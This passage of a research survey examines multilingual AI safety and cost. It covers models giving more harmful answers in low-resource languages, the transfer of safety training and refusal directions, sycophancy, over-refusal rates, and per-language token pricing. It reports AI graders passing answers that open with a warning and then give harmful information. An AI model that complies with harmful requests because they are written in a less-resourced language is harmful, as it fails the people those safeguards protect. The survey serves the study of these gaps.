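The disagreement between the AI and human graders in Japanese is larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was measuring. Using the AI grader alone could therefore have hidden that gap or created a false one, so Vij and colleagues used the human judgment wherever the two differed. They differed most often because the AI grader had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

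The AI grader's errors don't explain all of the disagreement. Most languages had only a few human graders, and some may have been stricter than others. This might help explain why disagreement was higher in Japanese than in Swahili, which has much less text. However, when an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different grades, the answers really differed in over 80% of cases.

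In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt "no" when refusing, in line with local ideas of politeness. A grader that searches for refusal phrases would miss many of these refusals.

Safeguards also stopped Dahir's AI grader, a Claude model, from grading 34 of the 800 answers. Dahir graded those by hand and checked a sample of 74 others, agreeing with the AI grader on all of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dahir could see the AI grader's labels and most answers were easy to classify. Answers that give partial help would be a harder test.

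### One confidence cutoff for every language

Some companies let software act on a model's decision only if the model's confidence in it is high enough. OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity offer services that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. An application can, for example, act on the most likely option if its probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise pass the request to a person.

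In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (October 2026), Yao, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a single confidence cutoff serves all languages equally. They gave models 1,000 everyday voice assistant requests in each of 51 languages and asked what the user wanted. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna recognized a question about the time with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English version passed the cutoff.

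| | gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests handled automatically | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Errors among handled English requests | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest such error rate in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

All three services handled a larger share of requests in English than in any other language. This was partly because the models made more mistakes in other languages, which justified lower confidence. But the gap remained when Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a model got right in both English and the other language. Among these, the English requests passed the cutoff more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

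The share of requests that go to a person even though the model was right is

accuracy − share handled × (1 − error rate among handled requests).

For English with gpt-6-luna, this is 78% − 59% × (1 − 0.051) = 22%. For Swahili it is 32%.

Awkward translations don't seem to be the cause. In a smaller test, native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests, which were then translated into English. The English versions still passed the cutoff more often, by 25 to 33 percentage points on requests that the models got right in both versions.

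A safety filter that blocks requests above a fixed score could have a similar problem. If harmful requests in Swahili got lower scores than the same requests in English, the filter would let more of the Swahili ones through. Yao and colleagues did not use harmful requests, so their results are evidence that a single cutoff can work better for some languages than others, but not that any safety filter has this problem.

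When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own cutoff, set to allow the same 5% error rate, the services still handled 17 to 19 percentage points more of the requests in English than in the average other language. At the 0.9 cutoff, translating each request into English reduced the gap in correctly answered requests to about one percentage point. With the cutoffs set for 5% errors, English stayed ahead even after translation.

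## Experiments on carrying safety training across languages

Testing a released model can show that it refuses less often in Somali than in English, but not why. Researchers who do the safety training themselves can compare a model before and after it in each language. Two such studies from 2024 seem to contradict each other. In one, training in English alone made models less toxic in 17 languages. In the other, safety training did little for low-resource languages even when it included examples in those languages.

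### English training and toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to make the non-toxic one relatively more likely. Before and after this training, in each language, each model wrote 25 short continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke insults, threats and similar text. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over 17 languages.

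| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained under 2% of their parameters, compared with all of mGPT's.

In mGPT, 36 neurons contributed to toxic text. A neuron is a small unit of the model that responds to some pattern in the text and makes certain next words more likely. Some of the 36 promoted related words in several languages, and safety training in English made them less active in the other languages too. The training worked across languages because it changed parts of the model that the languages share.

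Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least pretraining text of the 17. Li and colleagues also tested how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only mGPT's internal representations. Toxicity fell more in languages with more correct matches (correlation 0.73).

### Translated training and harmful requests

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied responses to harmful requests. They started with Llama 2 7B without safety training and trained it on ten languages at once, using an English set of safety examples and machine translations of it. Five of the languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). The table shows harmful answers as a share of on-topic answers, meaning those that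 either helped or refused.

| Safety training | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Translated examples, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version of the model | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The translated examples lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. (Shen and colleagues report 23 points for the high-resource languages, but they seem to have subtracted from 80.4, the starting rate of the other group. All three of their high-resource reductions are three points too large.)

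Reinforcement learning undid much of the gain. It relied on a second model to score the answers, and that model picked the better of two answers 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, about the same as guessing, and 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages.

Leaving out off-topic answers hides how little these models could do in low-resource languages, where only 36.8% of the chat version's answers were on-topic, compared with 90.8% in high-resource languages. Multiplying the averages gives a rough breakdown of all answers. Between the untrained model and the chat version, refusals rose from 7% to 58% of answers in high-resource languages and from 5% to 16% in low-resource ones. Harmful answers rose from 26% to 32% in high-resource languages, because the chat version gave far more on-topic answers, and barely changed in low-resource ones, from 20% to 21%. As in the Somali test,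 the two groups differ mostly in how often the model refused.

### Task, language and model

The two tasks make different demands. A model can become less toxic by avoiding certain words and themes, and even an incoherent continuation counts as a success if it is inoffensive. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to understand what the user wants and decline intelligibly. Li and colleagues say that how well this kind of training transfers between languages depends on the task. Earlier work found that English training transferred well for summarization but badly for question answering.

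The studies also tested different languages. Li and colleagues could test only languages that the toxicity-scoring service covered, which excluded Hausa and Kamba, among others. Among the 17 languages they tested, those with the least pretraining text improved least. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of languages.

Both studies used Llama 2 7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. But models do differ in how much they carry over, as a 2026 experiment on refusals shows. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, trained two models on English safety examples alone or on English examples plus translations. The percentages are harmful answers, averaged over English and other languages, on two sets of harmful requests:

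| | Before | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

Training on English examples removed over two thirds of Gemma 2's harmful answers on both sets, so refusals can carry over as well as toxicity training does. It didn't help Qwen3 on MultiJail, where the rate of harmful answers appears to rise. That rise may be a misprint, because elsewhere in the paper Qwen3 starts with a higher rate on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x. If the two starting figures were swapped, English training left the MultiJail rate almost unchanged, at 23.39% compared with 22.79%.

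### A shared refusal signal

Another way to study transfer is to look at what happens inside a model when it reads a harmful request. Each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, the model's internal state. Researchers average these states over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and take the difference:

refusal signal = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests.

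The result is a direction in the space of possible states. If the directions for two languages are parallel, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in a similar way in both.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created PolyRefuse, the test set from the previous section, and used it in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages. Strengthening the English direction also made models refuse more in other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, this eliminated harmful answers in most of those languages, but in Yoruba it only reduced them from 58% to 28%.

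If the signal is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages, so the signal is weaker. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be the average distance to requests of the same kind and *b* the average distance to requests of the other kind. The score is

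(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b),

averaged over all requests. It is close to 1 when the two kinds form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Harmful requests answered | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |

English has the highest separation score, but the score is a poor predictor of refusals in the other languages. German has the lowest score and almost as many refusals as English, while Yoruba has the second-highest score and hardly any refusals. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's high score to its tightly clustered harmful requests, which raise the score even though they lie close to the harmless ones. They warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

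The October 2026 paper *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* tested three more languages, all written in Cyrillic, on Qwen2.5 14B:

| | Harmful requests answered | Separation | Answered with a stronger English signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

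In this model, separation follows refusals much more closely, including for Yoruba. The signal from Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, was similar to the English one and affected refusals in other languages. The signals from Bashkir and Tajik didn't reliably affect refusals in any language, even their own. A shared signal therefore seems to develop only where a model already refuses fairly often.

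The Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at layer 30 of the model, where the researchers had compared the languages, but the two were more alike at layers 35 to 40, so the signal isn't simply missing in Bashkir. These results come from a single model and from machine translations. The researchers checked the translations using their knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native speakers.

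### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less of the English signal in four African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests and wrote a second version of each to suit local culture. The researchers then calculated how much of the English signal each language reproduced:

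share retained = (English signal · signal in L) ÷ (English signal · English signal).

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The share is 100% if the signal in language L fully reproduces the English one, 0% if the two are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposing directions. For Swahili in the Llama model, it is 4.73 ÷ 17.32 = 27%. These are the shares for the literal translations:

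| | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve shares are below 10%. The exception is Llama in Swahili, which fits native speakers' judgment that Llama refused comparatively well in that language. Culturally localized requests produced almost the same directions as literal ones, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996.

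Poor comprehension can't explain every failure. Mistral gave one coherent, grammatical answer in Swahili that complied with a harmful request. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the model understood the request but didn't connect it to refusal. In other cases the models copied the prompt, repeated themselves or switched languages, which looks more like a general failure to handle the language.

The results may differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because of the layer measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found the closest match between languages around layer 12, whereas the shares in the table come from layer 16. Oppong and colleagues also included no well-resourced language besides English. If German, for example, had retained only 15% by the same measure, the figures for the African languages would look less alarming. Their models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters,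 so the result may not hold for the much larger commercial models.

### Training the shared pathways

If languages share some of the parts of a model that produce refusals, training those parts should improve safety in several languages at once. Miao and colleagues looked for neurons that matter when a model refuses but not when it answers harmless questions. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers that tended to be active together or that influenced one another, and called these links safety pathways. Some pathways were common to English and the other languages, and harmful answers tended to be less common from the start in languages that shared more of them with English.

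They then trained only the parameters connected to the English pathways, under 1% of each model, on English safety examples and their translations. These are the percentages of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the grader:

| | AdvBench-x, before | After | MultiJail, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.54 | 0.58 | 14.60 | 1.27 |
| Chinese | 12.50 | 0.38 | 20.32 | 3.17 |
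| Korean | 19.23 | 0.58 | 52.38 | 1.98 |
| Bengali | 40.12 | 2.12 | 49.52 | 10.79 |
| Swahili | 48.56 | 1.35 | 37.78 | 5.71 |

The choice of pathways mattered more in Qwen3 than in Llama. As a control, Miao and colleagues trained an equal number of randomly chosen pathways on the same examples. In Llama, this achieved 85% of the reduction from training the safety pathways on MultiJail and 96% on AdvBench-x, so most of the gain came from the examples. In Qwen3, training random pathways lowered the MultiJail rate only from 28.11% to 26.94%, while training the safety pathways lowered it to 8.29%.

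The training also reduced harmful answers in languages that it left out. Miao and colleagues removed one language at a time from Gemma 2's training examples and tested the model in that language. Across five languages, the average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. The rate fell from 10.16% to 1.90% in Korean, but only from 13.02% to 7.30% in Bengali. The paper's main results give Gemma 2's starting rate in Bengali on the same test as 20.32%, so small differences between the paper's figures are weak evidence.

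Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Needless refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma 2 and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. Miao and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't cause excessive refusal, but this doesn't fit the increase in Qwen3. On a multilingual set of exam questions, all three models refused less than 1% of the time. XSTest was written in English and exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so neither check is a good test of needless refusals in a language such as Swahili.

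The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes several other ways to spread safety training across languages. One is to train a model to represent translations of the same request similarly, which requires no example answers in the target languages. The review also covers a risk of adapting a model to a new language. In a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, further training on a new language weakened existing safety training even when all the new text was harmless.

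### Rare fragments or scarce data

Tokenization could contribute to these failures. If a tokenizer splits words into fragments that rarely appeared together in pretraining, the model may represent those words poorly, and a harmful request then wouldn't produce the internal state that leads to refusal in English. Faruna calls a version of this idea "Refusal Centroid Drift".

The rival explanation is that the model was trained on too little text in the language, or too few safety examples, to learn what such requests mean and how to decline them. Better tokenization wouldn't fix that. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because languages with little text also tend to have high token premiums.

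Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* that tokenization affects how well safety training carries across languages. They tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, in six models and 38 languages. For each prompt, they gave the model two prepared replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, and recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability. Here are the rates of agreement for three of the models. The last column covers five languages, such as Khmer and Lao, that are almost absent from the data developers use to train assistants.

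| | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

In Mistral and Qwen2.5, sycophancy was higher in languages with more tokens per word. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues credit tokenizers suited to Indian scripts and call this causal evidence. But both developers also trained their models on more text in those languages, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

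The rise from 28% to 57% could reflect confusion as much as flattery, because a model that understood neither reply would agree about half the time. The gap was also about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones, which suggests the model has a general problem with the language. Tokens per word is a misleading measure for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words.

Even the sycophancy score depends on the tokenizer, because it averages surprisal over tokens. Suppose one reply has a total surprisal of 30 bits and the other 40, so the model assigns the first about 1,000 times the probability of the second. If the tokenizer splits the first into 10 tokens and the second into 20, their averages are 3 and 2 bits per token, and the test records a preference for the second.

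A better comparison keeps the model and tokenizer the same and varies the language. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 18 languages, and sorting their results by script separates data from tokenization to some extent. Each cell gives the average share of harmful answers among on-topic ones:

| | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.7% (7 languages) | 1.0% (2) |
| Low-resource | 32.0% (6) | 26.0% (3) |

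GPT-4's tokenizer generally gives languages in non-Latin scripts higher token premiums, but the low-resource languages in those scripts did slightly better than the ones in Latin script. If tokenization caused most of the gap, the languages in non-Latin scripts should have done worst. Armenian, with a token premium of about 10, had a harmful rate of 26%, while Igbo and Javanese, both in Latin script, had rates of 38% and 34%.

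Few languages have both a lot of data and a high premium. Russian comes closest here. It takes about twice as many bytes as English to express the same content, and 2% of the responses in Russian were harmful.

This comparison could hide a harmful effect of tokenization, because Armenian and Urdu may have more text online than Kamba or Luo. But the difference between high- and low-resource languages is so much larger than the difference between scripts that tokenization is unlikely to be the main cause.

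Other results are consistent with this. Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik share an alphabet, so their letters take the same number of bytes, but Qwen2.5 answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian and about 90% in the other two. Although Hausa uses mainly Latin letters, it retained no more of the English refusal signal than Amharic, which has its own script and a very high premium. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Czech was among the languages that improved least, despite its Latin script.

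Yoruba, another apparent example, is a poor test because it has both little data and a higher premium than Chinese or Vietnamese with GPT-4's tokenizer.

The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results either. Llama 3.1 answered 29.2% of harmful requests in Korean and 25.0% in Japanese, but only 10.0% in Thai, which has less text online. Tokenization can't easily explain this difference, because Thai letters take three bytes, as Korean and Japanese characters do. The grading may be partly responsible, since Wang and colleagues graded English translations of the answers, and models tend to refuse less bluntly in Korean and Japanese.

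There is also little direct evidence for the data explanation. Shen and colleagues gave the same safety training to a version of Llama 2 that had more multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than the ordinary version's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed the same.

Tokenization may still do some harm. Native speakers who checked answers for Oppong and colleagues found corrupted characters in Amharic, especially from Qwen2.5. A model that writes a letter as several bytes can get one of them wrong. Oppong and colleagues also say tokenization may have distorted their measurements, particularly in Amharic.

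Miao and colleagues reduced Llama's harmful answers in Bengali from 40% to 2% on one test without changing its tokenizer. This result contradicts Shah and colleagues' claim that an inefficient tokenizer permanently limits how safe a model can be in a language.

None of these studies changes the tokenizer while keeping the training text and safety training the same. OpenAI greatly reduced Armenian's token premium between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it also changed the model and its training. The experiments that varied only the tokenizer measured outcomes such as accuracy and prediction error, not refusals.

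The nearest substitute is *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026), which found that splitting the same text into unusual tokens can weaken a model's refusal signal, and that training for consistent behaviour helps preserve it. This shows that tokenization can affect refusals in principle. But those splits never occur in training, whereas models get at least some training on the normal tokens of Amharic or Bengali.

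### How many examples fit in a token budget

A high premium could also reduce the amount of safety training a language gets. If a developer allots each language a fixed number of tokens, then

examples = token budget ÷ (tokens per English example × token premium).

A budget of 10 million tokens holds 40,000 English examples of 250 tokens each. In a language that needs four times as many tokens for the same text, each example takes 1,000 tokens, so only 10,000 fit. For Hindi, the same budget holds about 8,400 examples with GPT-4's tokenizer and 25,500 with GPT-4o's.

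A developer can avoid this with little extra compute by counting examples instead of tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Keeping all 40,000 examples at a premium of 4 would take 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, still less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute for pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to write many answers and each one is longer in tokens.

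The budget effect also can't explain the gap that Shen and colleagues found, because they translated the same examples into every language. Good examples are probably harder to obtain than the compute to train on them. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

A limit on the length of each example could do more damage than a limit on the total. Miao and colleagues set a maximum of 512 tokens per example. An English example of 250 tokens fits, but its translation into a language with a premium of 4 would lose almost half its text. If the request comes first, most of the lost text would be the safe answer that the model was supposed to learn.

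## What users of different languages pay

Companies that sell access to their models charge software developers for every token the model reads or writes, usually with a higher price for writing:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

If a whole exchange is in one language, the token premium multiplies the cost of both the prompt and the response. Hindi has a premium of 1.61 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, so a question and answer in Hindi cost 61% more than in English. The surcharge is smaller if parts of the prompt, such as program code or the developer's instructions, stay in English.

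A premium also causes delay. A model writes one token at a time, so an answer with 1.61 times as many tokens takes about 1.61 times as long to write. Prompts are delayed less because a model can process their tokens together. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, an older model that reads text but doesn't write it, on the same sentences in many languages. Processing time rose linearly with the number of tokens, but Shan took only about twice as long as English despite having almost 19 times as many tokens.

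The third effect is on the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Dividing the window by a language's premium gives the amount of content that fits, measured in English tokens. By Serval's counts, a 128,000-token window filled with French text holds as much content as 81,000 to 98,000 tokens of English, depending on the tokenizer.

### The 2023 audit

Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, studied what these differences meant for customers of ChatGPT's programming interface. They covered 22 languages and five tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts, answering questions, and summarizing news in the same language or a different one. Most Indian languages in non-Latin scripts cost close to five times as much as English. For news summaries, Telugu and Amharic cost up to four times as much. (Five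 times is probably too low for Telugu, since later counts with the same tokenizer put its premium above eight.)

ChatGPT's context window was then 4,096 tokens, including the answer. Models often do better when the prompt contains a few worked examples, and these helped ChatGPT in most of the languages where they fitted. In Telugu and Amharic, most news articles left no room for even one example. Ahia and colleagues suspected that examples would have helped in these languages too, but couldn't test this.

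They also compared cost and test scores with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, for the main country where people speak each language. The table shows rank correlations:

| | Cost and development | Development and score | Cost and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | −0.41 | 0.34 | −0.61 |
| Summaries in the same language | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.23 |
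| Summaries in another language | −0.41 | −0.18 | 0.27 |

The first column supports the claim that people in less developed countries pay more. Ahia and colleagues also conclude that these people often get worse results, and call this "doubled unfairness", but only the fact-checking scores clearly support that conclusion. In same-language summaries, scores were higher for less developed countries.

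Later evidence is mixed on whether users of expensive languages also get worse answers. Somide compared token premiums with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.04). Amharic had by far the highest premium, yet GPT-4o was more accurate in Amharic (59%) than in Wolof (37%), which had a low premium. With only 15 languages, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.48 to 0.54, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages by Lundin and colleagues, which found lower accuracy in languages with more tokens per word.

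A customer can't change the tokenizer without changing the model, and Somide's comparison covered only one model. It therefore doesn't support Somide's conclusion that developers can choose a cheaper tokenizer without expecting to lose quality.

### Small bills and large ones

Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, looked at a more specific use, helping beginners fix errors in Python programs. They translated 120 pieces of tutoring text from English into five languages and counted the tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer and those of two models that anyone can download and run for free:

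| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

Only the Bengali and Hindi translations were checked by people who speak those languages. The Bengali text keeps error names such as "TypeError" in English, as Bengali teachers do, and this lowers the premium. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premium was 1.50 for all the longer items and 1.79 for the longer items written mostly in Bengali script.

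A school that can't afford a commercial model might run a free one on its own computer. It would pay nothing per token, but its students would wait longer for answers in Bengali than in English. If the computer generates 20 tokens per second, an explanation of 200 English tokens takes 10 seconds, and the Bengali version takes 45 seconds with Qwen2.5. The Bengali version also uses more memory and more of the context window.

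Google's Gemma 3, also free to download, is an exception. Its Hindi premium on news text is 1.34, lower than GPT-4o's.

For one student using a commercial model, the extra cost is tiny. Roy and colleagues estimate that using Bengali instead of English adds seven cents per thousand requests at GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens. Their estimate excludes the cost of the model's answers, and their figures imply that requests average only about 50 tokens in English.

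Somide gives the example of a company that handles a million requests a month, where each request and each answer contains as much content as 1,000 English words. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the service would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure is too high because it is based on tokens per word. With Churchill and Skiena's whole-text premium of 5.91, it would be about $1.08 million.

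Exchange rates add to the bill in countries whose currencies have fallen. Somide notes that a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, so a Nigerian company would pay 51% more in naira for the same bill in dollars. But the increase applies equally to its English and Yoruba services.

### Sessions that resend their history

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, or turns. At each turn, the software often sends the model the entire history again. Serval simulated an agent whose history grows by the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn. At turn *n*, the input is

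input tokens = 5,000 × premium × n.

The total over a session therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. At a constant price per token, a session in French always costs the same multiple of the English price, but the difference in dollars grows as the session gets longer.

Some companies also charge a higher price per token for long prompts. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro if the prompt has up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 if it is longer. Serval used a French premium of 1.41, measured with Gemma 3's tokenizer, so each turn adds 7,050 tokens in French. The French session starts paying the higher price at turn 29, twelve turns before the English session does. During those twelve turns, a turn in French costs 1.41 × 2 = 2.8 times as much as the same turn in English. Recomputing the totals from these assumptions gives:

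| Total input cost after | English | French | French surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 turns | $4.06 | $5.72 | 41% |
| 40 turns | $8.20 | $17.40 | 112% |
| 80 turns | $56.60 | $85.64 | 51% |

The surcharge falls again after turn 40 because the English session is by then also charged the higher price. A session that ended at 25 turns would not be charged the higher price in either language.

With a context window of 128,000 tokens, the French session would run out of room at turn 19 and the English one at turn 26. After that, the software has to drop or summarize part of the history.

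The simulation probably overstates the gap for a typical agent. It treats everything in the history as French prose, but a programming agent's history is full of code and error messages, which are the same for every user. It also assumes the company charges full price for text it has already processed.

### Cheaper tokens, caching and larger windows

Many companies offer caching, which means that they keep the results of processing earlier text and charge less when the customer sends it again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million new input tokens but only $0.20 per million cached ones. Suppose that a session adds 5,000 tokens per turn in English and 7,250 in French, using the premium of 1.45 that Serval measured for Claude's previous models. After 40 turns, the input costs are as follows, not counting any fee for storing the text:

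| | English | French | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $32.80 | $47.56 | $14.76 |
| With caching | $2.38 | $3.45 | $1.07 |

Caching removes most of the difference in dollars, but French still costs 45% more. Caching doesn't reduce how much of the context window the history takes up.

Price cuts make more uses affordable in every language, but they don't change the ratio between what speakers of different languages pay. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models use the same tokenizer, which OpenAI doesn't state in its price list, a Hindi speaker pays $3.22 for content that takes a million tokens in English. That is less than the $4 an English speaker paid with the older model, but an English speaker now pays $2.

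Context windows have grown even faster than prices have fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, about 256 times the size of ChatGPT's in the 2023 audit. In a language with a premium of 4.5, that window would hold as much content as 233,000 English tokens. The lost space no longer matters much for a short conversation, but it still matters for long documents, long agent sessions, and small models that run on a user's own computer.

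### Working in English behind the scenes

A service can also let people write in their own language while the model works mostly in English. This can save a lot of money with models that write out their reasoning before answering, because companies charge for the reasoning as output.

Take a question of 200 English tokens, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and an answer of 300. These are the costs with GPT-5.6 Sol, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and a Hindi premium of 1.61:

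| | Cost | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in English | 4.7 cents | |
| Everything in Hindi | 7.5 cents | +61% |
| Hindi question and answer, English reasoning | 5.1 cents | +9% |

Reasoning in English also removes most of the extra delay. The saving is much smaller for a task with little reasoning and a long answer, such as writing a letter in Hindi. If a separate model translates the question and the answer, the service also has to pay for the translation.

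The main risk is that translation loses some of the meaning. It can work well for simple requests, such as those in Yao and colleagues' voice assistant test. A question about a local law or a family relationship with no English name is harder to translate. And a Hindi speaker who doesn't read English can't check the reasoning.

### Charging for something other than tokens

A company could charge by the character instead. Google did this for its Cloud Natural Language service when Petrov and colleagues wrote their paper. The table compares the cost of the same content under both systems, relative to English, using the premiums for GPT-4o's tokenizer and the character counts from earlier sections:

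| | Charge per token | Charge per character |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.18 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 0.34 |
| Amharic | 5.91 | 0.67 |
| Shan | 8.10 | 1.42 |

Charging by the character would help speakers of all five languages and remove Hindi's surcharge. But Petrov and colleagues point out that Shan speakers would pay over four times as much as Cantonese speakers. English speakers would also pay about three times as much as Chinese speakers.

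The company's costs would still depend on tokens. It would earn about a ninth as much per token from Amharic as from English (0.67 ÷ 5.91), which would give it a reason to raise prices for everyone or neglect its Amharic customers.

Petrov and colleagues also consider using a second, fairer tokenizer only to count tokens for billing. This could equalize prices without retraining the model, but the model would be as slow as before and its context window would hold no more text. Ahia and colleagues suggest setting prices by language or region, taking into account how well the model works in each. This proposal has the same limits.

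Another option is to rent a computer by the hour. Users of languages that need more tokens still pay more, because a busy computer takes more hours to produce the same answers in those languages.

Only a fairer tokenizer would reduce the cost, the delay and the loss of context together. Petrov and colleagues estimate that English text would need 10% more tokens if English had only a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, leaving the rest for other languages.

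### The same news stories at current prices

Serval's token counts allow a comparison of companies on the same content. Suppose a publisher asks a model to proofread the 123 news stories in NTREX-128 and return the full text, so that the model reads and writes about the same number of tokens. The prices for Mistral and DeepSeek are from *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), which collected them in July 2026.

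| | Price per million tokens, input / output | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4.03 | $5.86 | $4.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.24 | $1.69 | $1.57 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $0.50 / $1.50 | $0.11 | $0.14 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.44 / $0.87 | $0.07 | $0.11 | $0.07 |

The Claude figures assume that Fable 5.2 has the same tokenizer as Fable 5.1. None of the figures includes reasoning, which could add a lot to the output.

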